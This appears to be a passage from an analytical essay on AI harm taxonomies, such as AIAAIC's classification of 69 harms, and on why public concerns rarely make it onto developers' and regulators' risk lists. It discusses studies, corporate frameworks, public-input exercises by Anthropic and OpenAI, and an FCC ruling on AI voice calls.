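AIAAIC is an independent project that records harm from AI and other automated systems. It based its classification of harms on its database of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 news, legal and research reports. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how more than 25 volunteers answered an open call and developed the classification. They studied earlier lists and human rights charters, asked about 50 database users what they needed, and consulted outside experts. Then they tested their draft by classifying 39 incidents over nine rounds, and revised the definitions wherever volunteers disagreed.

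The resulting list has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. They include addiction, loss of welfare benefits, wrongful arrest, and the erasure of a culture's ways of speaking or joking. The list covers harms such as losing a pension because of a software error, which is not among the EU code's four risks.

Abercrombie and colleagues compare their nine types of harm with eight other classifications. None of the eight covers all nine types, but each type appears in at least three of them. Starting from incidents therefore produced a list with wider coverage than any of the others, but no new types of harm. Some of the 69 specific harms might be missing from the other classifications, but the comparison covers only the types.

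It is also unclear how much the public contributed. Abercrombie and colleagues write that members of the public reviewed the classification, but they list as a limitation that nobody outside the working group had yet tested it. Perhaps some people commented on drafts but did not try to classify incidents with it. The volunteers included journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, so this was an open group of interested and often expert people, much like the participants in the EU's consultation.

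The classification deliberately lists harms rather than causes. "Loss of life" includes extinction, and it doesn't distinguish deaths caused by a rogue system from deaths in a car crash. Journalists and charities can use the list easily, but an engineer would have to go back to the incident reports to find a causal pathway to block.

### Why do public findings rarely reach these lists?

One explanation is that the findings are too general to act on. "People will lose trust in institutions" gives a developer nothing to test before releasing a model. Stories contain more steps, but they often combine several problems. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used stories written by GPT-4 to get lay people to propose remedies for harms to the news, partly because stories written by people tended to mix several impacts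 and were harder to use for questions about just one.

The other explanation is that the lists' owners define risk in a way that excludes these findings. Barnett and colleagues argue that most assessments use checklists of known impacts, which leave little room for harms that emerge only when people use a system. They also point out that companies often assess products they expect to profit from.

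Their own study shows how easily experts filter public concerns, even when they want to include them. The researchers started with harms from earlier scenario research and ranked them by human ratings, with the most weight on severity. One of them, a policy expert, then considered which of the top ten a policy could plausibly address, and replaced changing job roles, clickbait and a monopoly on opinion with bias, missing fact checks and overreliance on AI. Lay participants then suggested remedies, and the researchers removed those that could not become policy, such as asking families to step in when a relative becomes addicted to AI content. These decisions are sensible for a study about policy, but someone who read only the final list would not know that a monopoly on opinion had ranked in the top ten.

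The five threat models help us choose between the explanations. If vagueness were the main thing keeping threats off the lists, a detailed account by specialists should get on. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives such an account, but the threat it describes is not among OpenAI's tracked categories or the EU code's four risks. So the way the lists define risks matters a great deal, whoever proposes the threat.

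Applying OpenAI's conditions to public findings gives a similar result. In the stories about news, a tired journalist publishes AI text without checking it. The pathway is plausible and quite specific, but the harm falls far short of thousands of deaths, and testing the model can't measure newsroom pressure. The case of the child who tells an AI toy about abuse fails only some of the conditions. A toymaker could easily test how its product responds, but one child's suffering also falls below the severity threshold.

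A company can defend that threshold because tests for dangerous abilities are expensive, and a framework that tracked every harm would probably track each one poorly. The defence is weaker if no other binding list covers the harms the framework excludes. It relies on product safety law to deal with the toy, and on editors and media regulators to deal with the newsroom.

### Has public input changed anything?

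Barnett and colleagues turned their participants' favourite proposals into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. This makes the proposals easier to use, but much more would have to happen before a rule changed.

In a clearer case, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the written principles it used in training. The public had therefore changed a widely used product. The change was small, one principle in a long document, and it mainly drew attention to a group the developers had not mentioned enough.

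In 2025, OpenAI similarly asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests, compared their judgments with its rules for model behaviour, and revised some of the rules. In both cases the company chose the question and decided which answers to adopt. Both companies asked how an AI system should behave and used the answers in documents on that subject. Neither asked the public which catastrophes to test for, so it isn't surprising that their lists of dangerous abilities stayed the same.

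Real incidents can have a quicker effect than published scenarios. In February 2024, a month after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telephone regulator, ruled that existing restrictions on automated calls with artificial voices also covered voices made with AI. Diakopoulos and Johnson's scenarios had been in print for more than four years by then. The commission had opened an inquiry into the subject the previous November, so the calls probably sped up a decision already under way.
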